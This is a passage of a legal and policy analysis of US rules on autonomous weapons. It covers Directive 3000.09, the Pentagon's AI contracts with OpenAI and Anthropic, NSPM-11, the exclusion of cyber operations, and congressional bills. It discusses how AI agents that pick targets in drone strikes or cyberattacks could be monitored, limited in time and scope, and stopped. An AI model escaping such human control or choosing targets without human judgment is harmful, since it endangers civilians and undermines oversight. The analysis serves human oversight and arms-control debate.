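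Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment for autonomous weapons, not a human in the loop. The clause would prevent OpenAI's models from controlling nuclear weapons if the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop still holds, but it might not prevent them from choosing targets for the Army's drone.

The contract then cites the directive by name and date (25 January 2023) for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. OpenAI says this reference binds the Pentagon to those standards even if the Pentagon later changes its policy.

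Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the contract language OpenAI published does not freeze the law. They read the sentence about testing as a description of existing policy rather than a promise. They also argue that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), for example, the Supreme Court held that contracts requiring savings banks to follow "all applicable statutes" covered later statutes too. Parties who want to freeze the law normally include an explicit clause, and OpenAI's published language has none.

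The argument from *Winstar* is less decisive than it seems, because that case concerned whether a contract could hold back Congress, while a promise to keep following a 2023 testing standard would restrict only the Pentagon. Contracts often adopt the terms of a dated document, so the date gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its contract freezes the 2023 text. The bigger problem for OpenAI is that the sentence on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, so a change in policy could loosen it. Even if OpenAI is right about the freeze, it has only preserved the 2023 text, which permits autonomous weapons.

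Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on three safeguards: the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and engineers with security clearances monitor the work. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access would stop a drone from using OpenAI's models once it lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a launcher while connected.

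### What NSPM-11 changes for vendors

Those technical safeguards may conflict with NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after OpenAI's deal. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the military depends. It also bars companies from making material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety filters and can update them. The White House seems to have wanted to rule out filters that could block a soldier's request during an operation, unless the Pentagon had approved them.

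The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. This requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency head may make exceptions for up to a year at a time but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and notes that most people see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the wording is less clear because it refers to a company's capability to prevent use. Anthropic's limits gave it a right to complain about a breach of contract but no means of stopping Claude. A vendor could argue that such a limit complies with NSPM-11,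 but this would help little if the Pentagon refused to sign the contract.

### What "any lawful use" leaves to the directive

Suppose the Army wants a foundation model to select targets for its drone. The table compares what three kinds of contract would allow, based only on their wording about weapons.

| Contract term | Could the model select the drone's targets? | Who could relax the limit |
|---|---|---|
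| No lethal autonomous warfare (Anthropic) | No, even after a successful senior review | Only Anthropic and the Pentagon together |
| Any lawful use (the January memo) | Yes, if the use is lawful | The contract has no limit of its own |
| All lawful purposes, except where law or policy requires human control (OpenAI) | Yes, unless such a requirement exists | The Pentagon, where the requirement comes from its own policy |

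A contract that allows any use Pentagon policy allows is only as strict as that policy. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, made this point about OpenAI's contract, telling Howard and Versweyveld that the Pentagon can "change its own policies whenever it wants". If the Pentagon dropped the senior review, OpenAI would have little ground to object under its published terms, apart from its argument about the freeze.

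A bare "any lawful use" clause may be even looser, because the Pentagon could break its own directive without necessarily breaking the law. The vendor would then have no grounds for complaint under the contract, even if the Army had skipped a required review. OpenAI's version is better because it at least mentions department policy.

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare is stricter than the directive, but it does not cover targeting software whose recommendations people approve. If officials are right that people made the final decisions in Iran, the reported use of Claude there would not have breached that limit.

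The directive and Anthropic's contract might also lead to the same result for now. If Amodei is right that Claude can't select targets reliably, a drone that used it should fail the directive's tests. The results would differ if the weapon were exempt or had a waiver, or if the officials approved it on weak evidence. They would also differ if the models became reliable enough to pass, because the directive would then allow the weapon while Anthropic's contract still prohibited it.

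### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Lin summarised the department's position this way in an earlier ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth wrote more bluntly that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

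This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company's limits can change with its management or commercial interests. If the suppliers of maps, satellites and chips all set their own conditions, commanders would struggle to know what they were allowed to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies essential AI and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

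The argument supports buying from another supplier better than it supports blacklisting Anthropic. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose one. Refusing to sell a product for a particular use doesn't give a company control of the army. The only possible supplier would have more influence, but Hegseth himself said that the department had many other suppliers. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy AI from several vendors so that this remains true.

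The appeal to elected government is also weaker when the limit comes from Directive 3000.09, because an appointed official can rewrite it. The Pentagon's case would be stronger if a statute set the limits on autonomous weapons, because a vendor that insisted on stricter terms would then be challenging a decision by Congress.

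## The exclusion of cyber operations

Paragraph 1.1.b.(1) of the 2023 directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive's requirements for senior review, testing, training and human judgment therefore don't apply to an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network and chooses which machines to disable. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had a similar boundary, ruling out lethal autonomous warfare but allowing offensive cyber operations.

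The Department of Defense's 2012 text excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 revision replaced "systems" with "capabilities" and dropped the last three words. On paper, this exclusion is slightly broader because it no longer depends on what the tool is for. Neither version defines the excluded term. The change probably made little practical difference, and Scharre, who commented only on the changes he considered most significant, did not mention it.

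### Hacking, being hacked and jamming

The exclusion covers the cyber operations that US forces carry out. Weapons must still meet cybersecurity rules, which appear throughout the directive. Developers must protect an autonomous weapon against hackers, and testers must run repeated cyber tests to verify that it is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace". Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that this matters so much for autonomous weapons because a hack could put the weapon under the enemy's control, whereas a malfunction leaves it under no one's control.

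The directive also covers non-kinetic weapons such as jammers, although most of these are exempt from the senior review. The exemption applies to weapons used "in accordance with DoDD 3000.03E", the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons (*DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy*, 2013), but that policy does not apply to jamming or cyber operations. A strict reader could conclude that no jammer qualifies. More likely, the drafters meant only that a weapon must follow the policy where the policy applies. The 2012 text used electronic attack as its example of the exemption, and the flow chart in the 2023 text doesn't mention the non-lethal policy.

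A tool that disables equipment through the equipment's own software probably falls under the cyber exclusion, even if it looks like a jammer. According to *Cyber Operations in DOD Policy and Plans* (Theohary and Harrington, 2015), the Pentagon's definition of cyberspace includes "embedded processors and controllers". The small computer that steers a drone is therefore part of cyberspace. The table compares four ways to stop the same enemy drone.

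| Method | Position under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| A supervised gun shoots it down during a swarm attack on a base | Covered, but exempt from the senior review |
| An automatic jammer drowns out its radio link | Covered, but normally exempt from the senior review |
| A transmitter sends it code that shuts down its flight controller | Probably excluded |
| Malware reaches its flight controller through the enemy's network | Excluded |

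It is unclear whether the directive covers the transmitter, because it emits a radio signal like a jammer and a military service could mount it on a weapon. A sensible dividing line would include tools that overwhelm the drone's receiver and exclude those that change what its software does. Oddly, this would exempt code that could drop the drone onto a crowd from the testing standards that the jammer has to meet.

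### The drafters' reasons

Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the drafters left cyber operations out of the 2012 text because they expected enough trouble getting any policy on autonomy through the bureaucracy, not because they considered autonomous cyberweapons unimportant. They thought that including cyber operations would very likely have meant achieving nothing. This reason is convincing for 2012 but much weaker for 2023, when the policy had existed for ten years and officials were only revising it.

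About a week after the first directive came out, Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the Pentagon wanted more automation in offensive cyber operations because of speed and a shortage of specialists. One of its research programmes, Plan X, was studying how planners could mark actions for a system to carry out "without operator monitoring". But missiles are fast too, and the directive exempts defences against them, such as Phalanx, only from the senior review. Speed could justify a similar exemption for cyber defences, but not the exclusion of all cyber operations from the directive.

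Cyber operations also had their own approval process. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Readies Elements Crucial to Cyber Operations*, Eric Rosenbach, a Pentagon cyber official under President Obama, described a year-long effort to improve decisions about when to use them. He expected offensive operations to be extremely rare and the president to decide on each one. Presidential approval is a stronger check than three officials' signatures, but it covers whether to attack, not how much the software may decide afterwards.

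Presidential approval also fits less well with the Pentagon's current plans to make cyber capabilities a routine part of operations, because a president can't personally consider every use. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of war for cyber policy, told a conference in 2026 that cyberspace can no longer be "a separate operational silo", according to AFCEA, a military communications association. She wants planners to build cyber capabilities into operations from the start.

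Secrecy is a poor reason to exclude cyber operations. The Pentagon already keeps its reviews of physical weapons classified, so it could classify its reviews of cyber tools too. In July 2026 it published its rules for testing cyber weapons, after restricting the distribution of the 2022 version.

Cyber operations seldom kill anyone. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020), law professor Ashley Deeks noted that very few known operations had caused enough damage to count as a use of force under international law. But the directive expressly covers non-lethal force, and a cyber operation could still do grave harm. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave Scharre the example of an automated counterattack that crashes an aircraft without anyone having decided to shoot it down.

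The best reason for the exclusion is that targets and engagements are hard to define in a network. Experts don't agree on what a cyberweapon is, and a lot of malware is autonomous in the simple sense that it copies itself from machine to machine. Stuxnet, the worm that the US and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had safeguards to limit its effects on computers that were not its target. If every computer it infected was a target, Stuxnet was an autonomous weapon, and so is almost any worm. If only the centrifuges count, its makers had arguably selected a specific target group, which would make it semi-autonomous, and its spread would be more like a missile's flight to its target.

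Diplomats have mostly avoided this problem. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2017), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that international talks on autonomous weapons focused on conventional systems.

The Pentagon could solve much of this problem by defining an engagement as the point when a cyber tool disrupts something. Its 2026 testing rules already distinguish tools that gain access to a network from those that create "denial effects", meaning degradation, disruption or destruction. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a worm that accidentally slows every computer it passes through, but the directive could treat that as a failure, as it does when a missile hits the wrong ship.

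### The rules for military cyber operations

Cyber operations have plenty of rules, but the public ones ask little about autonomy.

During Trump's first term, a classified presidential order, NSPM-13, set out how officials approve offensive cyber operations. According to Deeks, Congress struggled for months to see it, and the White House showed it to members only in 2020. Because the order is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it limits what software may decide.

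**Cyber Command's authorities.** Cyber Command is the combatant command for cyber operations. A 2018 law allows it to make an "appropriate and proportional" response if the president and the Secretary of Defense determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks against the US. The Pentagon's strategy is to "defend forward", which the Congressional Research Service explains as disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. The 2018 law does not limit how much of its response Cyber Command may automate.

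The Department of Defense's *Law of War Chapter XVI Cyber Operations* (2015) cites US policy that the law of war applies in cyberspace, although some points may need clarification. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Offensive Cyber Strategy* describes an Air Force document that calls for a legal review of cyber capabilities, including their accuracy and lethal characteristics. Autonomy matters only indirectly in such a review. Lawyers would object to an agent that can't tell military machines from civilian ones, but not necessarily to letting an agent choose its targets.

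Legal oversight may also weaken in a major war. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* predicts that armed forces would move control of cyber effects from specialised headquarters to tactical units, which would have fewer opportunities for legal advice. These units would also find an agent that needs little supervision most useful.

The Secretary of Defense must report to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of using the 2018 authority, and include the action in a quarterly report. As Deeks describes them, these reports cover what Cyber Command did, not whether a person or a program chose the targets. The newer laws on autonomous weapons don't fill this gap, because they rely on reviews and waivers that cyber tools don't need. Deeks worries that legislators may not know that an autonomous system exists or, if they do, what to ask about it.

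The most relevant rule on testing is the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), in force since 15 July. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over Claude, approved it. It expressly covers code that uses AI to decide how to cause an attack effect. Testers must first assess the hazards to critical infrastructure and to systems such as nuclear command and control. They then work through about 25 topics, including collateral damage, misuse, and whether an enemy could capture the tool and reuse it.

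None of the 25 topics is autonomy or human judgment. The closest is "command and control", which a careful tester could use to ask who can stop the tool. But the rule does not require anyone to justify letting software choose the targets.

The testing rule also excludes unmodified, publicly available software. If a unit used an off-the-shelf AI agent without changing it, the Pentagon could argue that the agent needed no testing. The clause on AI decision logic supports the opposite conclusion, so it would help if the Pentagon clarified which provision prevails.

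Combatant commanders can waive only some of the tests in an emergency. For operations under Cyber Command's authorities, they need its commander's permission. The service must complete the skipped tests later, although there is no deadline. This requirement makes the waiver better than the one in Directive 3000.09.

### What AI can do, and what is known of US use

In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in April, Sutton (2026) described AI as a way to increase the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyber operations. She said "AI-enabled cyber effects" were already arriving, but did not say whether US forces or their enemies were producing them. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in offensive operations, but this does not establish that it did so. The testing rule is a further hint that the Pentagon has AI-enabled attack tools or expects to have them, since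 it would otherwise have little reason to cover them.

More is public about older defensive systems. Deeks describes Tutelage, which inspected three million packets of data per second on a Pentagon network to block attacks. In 2017 the Pentagon signed a contract for defensive software that could find, patch and exploit flaws in programs, an ability that is also useful for attack.

That technology came from a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines found and repaired software flaws without human help. An organiser told Scharre at the time that software able to write new code to reach a goal was as hard to predict as time travel. AI models now routinely write code in this way.

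An agent that can revise its own tools doesn't have to wait for a programmer, which removes a limit that used to help defenders. The Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers starting in 2008, found its updates automatically, but people still had to write them. Defenders were therefore competing with human programmers, and they eventually contained the worm.

### An AI agent goes through the directive's checks

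Suppose Cyber Command wants an AI agent to disable the computers that support an enemy's air defences. An officer doesn't know which machines those are, so the agent has to find them and choose which to disrupt. The officer gives it six hours. If the directive applied, the agent would count as an autonomous weapon, because the officer has specified a kind of target rather than a discrete group of targets.

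The table applies the main checks before fielding, along with the directive's limits on time and area.

| Requirement | Does it carry over? | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Yes | A built-in expiry, which Stuxnet had, that also stops any copies |
| Geographic area | No | Needs a different kind of boundary |
| Stopping or asking for input | Mostly | The agent can stop, but the machines it disabled may stay down |
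| Monitoring for changes | Yes | Staff must watch for changes in the network, which can happen within hours |
| Realistic testing | Partly | Testers may never have seen the enemy's network |
| Rapid reprogramming | Partly | Copies that have lost contact cannot receive a correction |
| Training and clear controls | Yes | Operators must be able to see what the agent is doing and switch it off |
| Legal review | Yes | Lawyers need evidence of how it tells military machines from civilian ones |

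A geographic limit keeps the radar-hunting drone away from the next town. It would do little to contain the agent, because the air-defence software might run on a server in another country that also holds a hospital's records. A better limit would depend on who owns a machine and what the machine does.

In its testing rule, the Pentagon already uses "red space" for networks that an enemy owns or controls, "blue space" for those the US and its partners protect, and "gray space" for the rest. An order to stay in red space would be the nearest equivalent to the drone's box, but it wouldn't be enough. An enemy government's network may include its hospitals, and a hijacked civilian computer could count as red space because the enemy controls it, even though someone else owns and needs it.

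Human judgment is harder to assess than it may appear from the table. The officer who launches the drone knows that it will either attack a radar or do nothing, but the agent might reach its goal through steps that nobody listed in advance. The officer can therefore exercise judgment over the agent only if tests have shown roughly what those steps could be. Testers could build a copy of an air-defence network, with civilian systems attached, on the Pentagon's closed cyber ranges. The real network will differ from the copy, so the agent should stop whenever it reaches a machine it can't identify.

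The agent also needs a check that the directive lacks. Unlike a missile strike, damage to a computer can sometimes be reversed. The approvers should ask whether Cyber Command could restore a machine that the agent disabled by mistake, and how long that would take, because a week's outage would harm a hospital much more than an hour's.

### Extend the directive or write a separate rule?

If the exclusion were deleted, a software agent that disrupts computers would probably still be exempt from the senior review, as a jammer is, because it usually applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The reference to the non-lethal weapons policy would again make the exemption less certain, because that policy also excludes cyber operations. Only tools that could kill would clearly need the three officials' approval. The others would have to meet the ordinary standards for testing, training and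 judgment.

That division is reasonable, and a much lighter burden than one might expect from Scharre's account of 2012. But the Pentagon would also have to rewrite the definitions of a target and an engagement, replace the geographic limit, and reconcile the directive's testing rules with those it published in July. Together, these changes would more or less amount to a separate cyber rule inside the directive.

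The main argument for using the directive anyway is that it brings in people from outside the organisation that wants the weapon. Deeks argues that officials and lawyers from several agencies should help set the rules for autonomous cyber tools before anyone uses them. She is right about the timing, because if a program reacts in milliseconds, people can make a real decision only before they switch it on.

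Automated "hacking back", in which a program counterattacks the computers that seem to be attacking it, shows why outsiders should be involved. Work was willing to let a machine decide whether to counterattack, and compared this to missile defence, where everyone "coming at you" is an enemy. Brad Tousley of DARPA, another defence official whom Scharre interviewed, saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations.

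Work's comparison is weak because attackers often route their attacks through other people's computers. A missile flying at a ship is almost certainly hostile, but the computer sending malicious traffic may belong to a hospital that doesn't know it is being used. In 2018, Scharre knew of no public case of automated hacking back, but he warned that two countries using it could escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene.

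A separate rule is better for most cyber tools, and the Pentagon could base it on the July testing rule. The new rule would also need to specify what an agent may choose on its own, whose systems and which functions are off limits, when the agent expires, and how operators would restore a machine the agent disabled by mistake. With a separate rule, the Pentagon would not have to send every new version of a program to three busy senior officials.

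But better tests can't replace independent approval, especially when the commanders who want a tool can waive some of the tests. Agents that choose their own targets and could plausibly kill people or shut down critical infrastructure should also go through the senior review. The hazard assessment that testers must already do would identify most of these agents.

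## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and a chance to close gaps such as the cyber exclusion. The deadline was 3 September, but as of 6 December there was no public sign of a new version and no official explanation for the delay. Both houses of Congress were also working on rules for autonomous weapons, but neither set appeared to have become law.

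### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The 2023 directive is almost certainly still in force. A directive normally stays in force until the Pentagon replaces or cancels it, and NSPM-11 did neither. The memorandum rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", but the directive is 21 months older than Biden's memorandum, so it is unlikely to count as associated guidance. Trump also ordered an update to the directive in NSPM-11, which he is unlikely to have done if he meant to cancel it.

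The Pentagon could have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Secrecy is less likely for the directive, because both earlier versions were public. The defence policy act for 2024 also requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it made the change, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). If the Pentagon had issued the update on time, the committees should have known by early October, and someone in Congress would probably have mentioned it.

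A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due on the same day as the update. It could contain instructions on autonomous weapons that would never appear in a public directive.

Missing the deadline has few consequences. NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable in court, so it is mostly up to Trump to insist on the update. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been working on other plans for autonomous weapons. The 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command set deadlines of 4 December for instructing the services on robotics career fields and 7 January for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command. Vincent's account of the memo doesn't list the directive among the milestones, but little can be inferred from this because the Pentagon's policy office is responsible for the directive, not the team setting up the command.

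### What NSPM-11 orders

Section 3(a) of the White House memorandum, a single sentence, requires the Secretary to issue an updated directive and the department to review it every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The aim is the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The directive must also be consistent with the general AI policy in section 2.

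The sentence does not mention human judgment, the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver, and it does not require the Pentagon to extend the directive to targeting software or cyber operations. The Pentagon could comply by adding a paragraph on AI or by rewriting the whole text. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) described the memorandum as ordering "a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI". That may be right about the memorandum as a whole, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers only to "an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems".

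The phrase about the chain of command has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean that an AI weapon must never go beyond its commander's orders, which would limit autonomy. It could also mean that an AI model must not refuse a lawful order because of limits its manufacturer built in. Trump signed the memorandum three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, so the drafters probably had the second meaning in mind. An update based on the first meaning would tighten the rules for weapons, while one based on the second would mainly affect suppliers.

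Section 2 also leaves open how strict the update should be. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials who dislike the senior review could easily call it one. But it also requires rigorous testing, and some of the memorandum's definitions are stricter than the directive. For example, a robust AI system must maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", while the directive's AI principles require testing only within a system's defined uses. If the Army planned to use an AI version of its radar-hunting drone only over open desert, the memorandum would still give testers a reason to try it over a busy port.

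The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system "and take corrective action as needed". Applying this definition to the radar-hunting drone raises the same difficulty as applying the directive's principle that people must be able to switch AI off. The update would need to clarify whether a drone that can break off its own attack is controllable enough.

The annual review is a big change for a directive that could otherwise go ten years without one. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date after six months and must also account for what adversaries are developing. A yearly deadline would at least force officials to look at gaps in the directive, such as its lack of provisions on foundation models.

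The disadvantage is that the rules could change while a weapon is in development. The Army might design its drone to satisfy one version of the directive and face a different one at the second senior review. The Pentagon could avoid most of this trouble by holding each weapon to the version that applied at its first approval, unless a later change fixed a serious safety problem.

### Would a rewrite loosen the rules?

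Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, told NOTUS he didn't want the Pentagon to move so fast that it made policy without thinking about the consequences. His larger fear is that removing humans from the decision to attack makes it easier to kill people, and so easier to go to war. He wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering for the update, and had no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, objects more broadly that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

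The administration's documents give critics some reason to worry. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik et al.). NSPM-11 begins with a complaint that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

An unnamed official answered for the Pentagon, repeating the assurance that a human is always in the loop. This barely addresses Gallego's letter, because even if it describes current practice, it is not a promise to keep the senior review or anything else in the 2023 text.

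The existing text already allows part of what Gallego fears, because it lets the Pentagon field weapons that choose their own targets. A rewrite could still remove a lot, including the approval by officials from outside the service and the rule that the relevant personnel must be able to explain how a weapon works. Dropping the limits on time and area would be worse, because those limits apply even to weapons that are exempt from the review or have a waiver.

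Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, is less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He has good reason to, because soldiers have to fight alongside these weapons and no commander wants one that attacks its own side. But the military's incentive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians, and it didn't stop the Army from sending poorly trained Patriot crews to Iraq in 2003.

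Horowitz also sees an opportunity for Congress to pass a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions about the use of force. This part of his answer is more persuasive because a law would not depend on whether the Pentagon's current leaders deserve his trust.

### The Senate committee's text

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the 2027 defence policy act, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Liang traces most of its autonomy provisions to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The committee largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

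The draft would put the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require systems to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Neither phrase rules out much on its own, so the draft's effect depends on its more detailed provisions.

The most important of these would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. The draft also sets criteria for testing. The Pentagon's testing office, whose staff has been cut, would have to make sure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

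Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft does not directly address the waiver, so its future is unclear. If the law required approval without exception, the Deputy Secretary could not waive it, because a directive can't override a statute. But Congress passed a permanent law only last year that requires the Pentagon to report waivers, which suggests that Congress expects them to continue. The committee should settle this in the text. Basumallik and colleagues would consider keeping some waiver power, and suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit it. They would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than planned.

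The draft would require systems to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. Read literally, these requirements would go much further than the 2023 text, which also allows unsupervised weapons. Nobody could supervise the radar-hunting drone after launch, so under that reading the Army would have to abandon it or give it a communications link.

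A separate Senate bill, published on the government's GovInfo site, has similar requirements but applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable". It requires supervision and a means of stopping an attack "when appropriate given system design". The Army could therefore argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a communications link. The qualification makes some sense, since a rule without it could also cover ordinary homing missiles, but it lets a weapon's designer decide how much supervision the law requires.

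The separate bill also calls for fail-safes that enable manual control when an enemy jams a system. This could work for a gun with its crew nearby, but it is much harder for a drone 50 kilometres away because jamming cuts the link that manual control depends on. A more realistic fail-safe would make the drone abort its attack when jammed, but the drone would then be useless in the conditions for which the Army wants it.

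The draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. The 2023 text calls for auditable technology and data sources, but does not expressly require a record of each selection. Phalanx could easily keep such records because it is not destroyed when it attacks. A drone that explodes would destroy its records unless it transmitted them first. The Army could keep the drone's software version, its target library and the officer's order, but these would show only what the drone was supposed to attack, not what its sensors detected.

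The Pentagon would have to keep an incident repository that tracks system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, it would also have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. Records of near misses could be especially useful because near misses happen more often than disasters. If a drone repeatedly locks onto civilian radars and breaks off at the last moment, the Army should find out before a drone attacks one. The senior approvers could also use these records to decide whether a retrained model needs another review. The main difficulty would be getting units to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

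**Nuclear weapons.** The draft prohibits the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The ban would be stronger than the Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, which is only policy. But Liang notes that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June proposal to ban AI for nuclear targeting. A president could still order a launch against targets that an AI system had chosen. This is a considerable gap because people readily follow a machine's advice.

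According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the rules beyond weapons to Maven, which the 2023 directive mostly leaves out. The standard is still vague, and the Pentagon could claim to have met it at Minab if a person approved the strike. The draft would also require the Pentagon to review and verify AI models and assess their effects on privacy, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

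Another section, from a bill by the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". This could matter for human oversight, because staff who can no longer find targets without software will struggle to spot the software's mistakes.

Several experts interviewed by the Small Wars Journal (2026) doubted that the draft would be enough. One of them, Tsotniashvili, called it a step forward but wanted more specific rules to make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argued that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. For example, an engineer decides how closely a signal must match the radar-hunting drone's library to trigger an attack, perhaps years before an officer draws a box on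 a map. The requirements for testing and records would therefore do more to control the drone than another general statement about its operator's judgment.

### The House text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on 5 June, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. The bill would order the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and military AI, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of becoming law. Liang reports that the Pentagon would have to consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but that the House committee gave fewer details and deferred more to the Pentagon.

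The clearest requirement is that the updated policy "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force", as Basumallik and colleagues quote it. The policy must also include procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" that force. Under the 2023 text, such people must take appropriate care, but the Pentagon isn't required to identify them. The new procedures would make it easier to find out who approved a mistaken strike, and officers might check targets more carefully if they knew their names would be on the record.

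Under the House text, the Pentagon could abolish the senior review and still comply, as long as the new policy covered what the law required. This has the advantage of flexibility, and Rounds is right that detailed rules about AI can quickly become outdated. But that is a better argument for letting the Pentagon choose its test methods than for letting it drop the review. Having someone outside the Army check the Army's weapons is just as useful when AI improves. Congress could require the review by law and leave most of the technical standards to the department.

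The House deadline is also much later than Trump's. If the act became law in December 2026, the Pentagon would have until December 2027. The Pentagon could argue that the update Trump has already ordered would satisfy the House requirement, if it covered the same topics.

### Where the bills stand

The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, a 14 July motion to move towards debate on the committee's bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked the motion because of the war with Iran, not because of the bill's provisions on autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists several more motions to take up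 the bill that month.

There is little sign of progress since then. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's draft. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The Pentagon was still waiting for Congress to authorise its Autonomous Warfare Command. The Senate draft includes a similar command under a different name (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026).

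As of 6 December, there was no sign of a compromise text or final passage, so it was too early to tell which provisions would survive. This could change quickly, because Congress finished the previous year's act in December. Negotiators from the two chambers could adopt the Senate's rules, settle for the House's order to update the policy, or drop both.

### The four texts compared

The table covers the 2023 directive, NSPM-11, and the House and Senate drafts from June.

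| Question | 2023 text | NSPM-11 | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the senior review fixed in law? | No, it is Pentagon policy | No | Yes | No, the Pentagon would update its own policy |
| Can the Pentagon waive the review? | Yes, for urgent military need | Left to the Pentagon | Unclear | Apparently left to the Pentagon |
| Does it reach targeting software? | Only as part of a weapon | Yes, if it uses AI | Yes, if it uses AI to plan attacks | Probably, if it uses AI |
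| Does it reach foundation models? | Only inside a weapon | Yes | Yes | Probably, where the military uses them for force |
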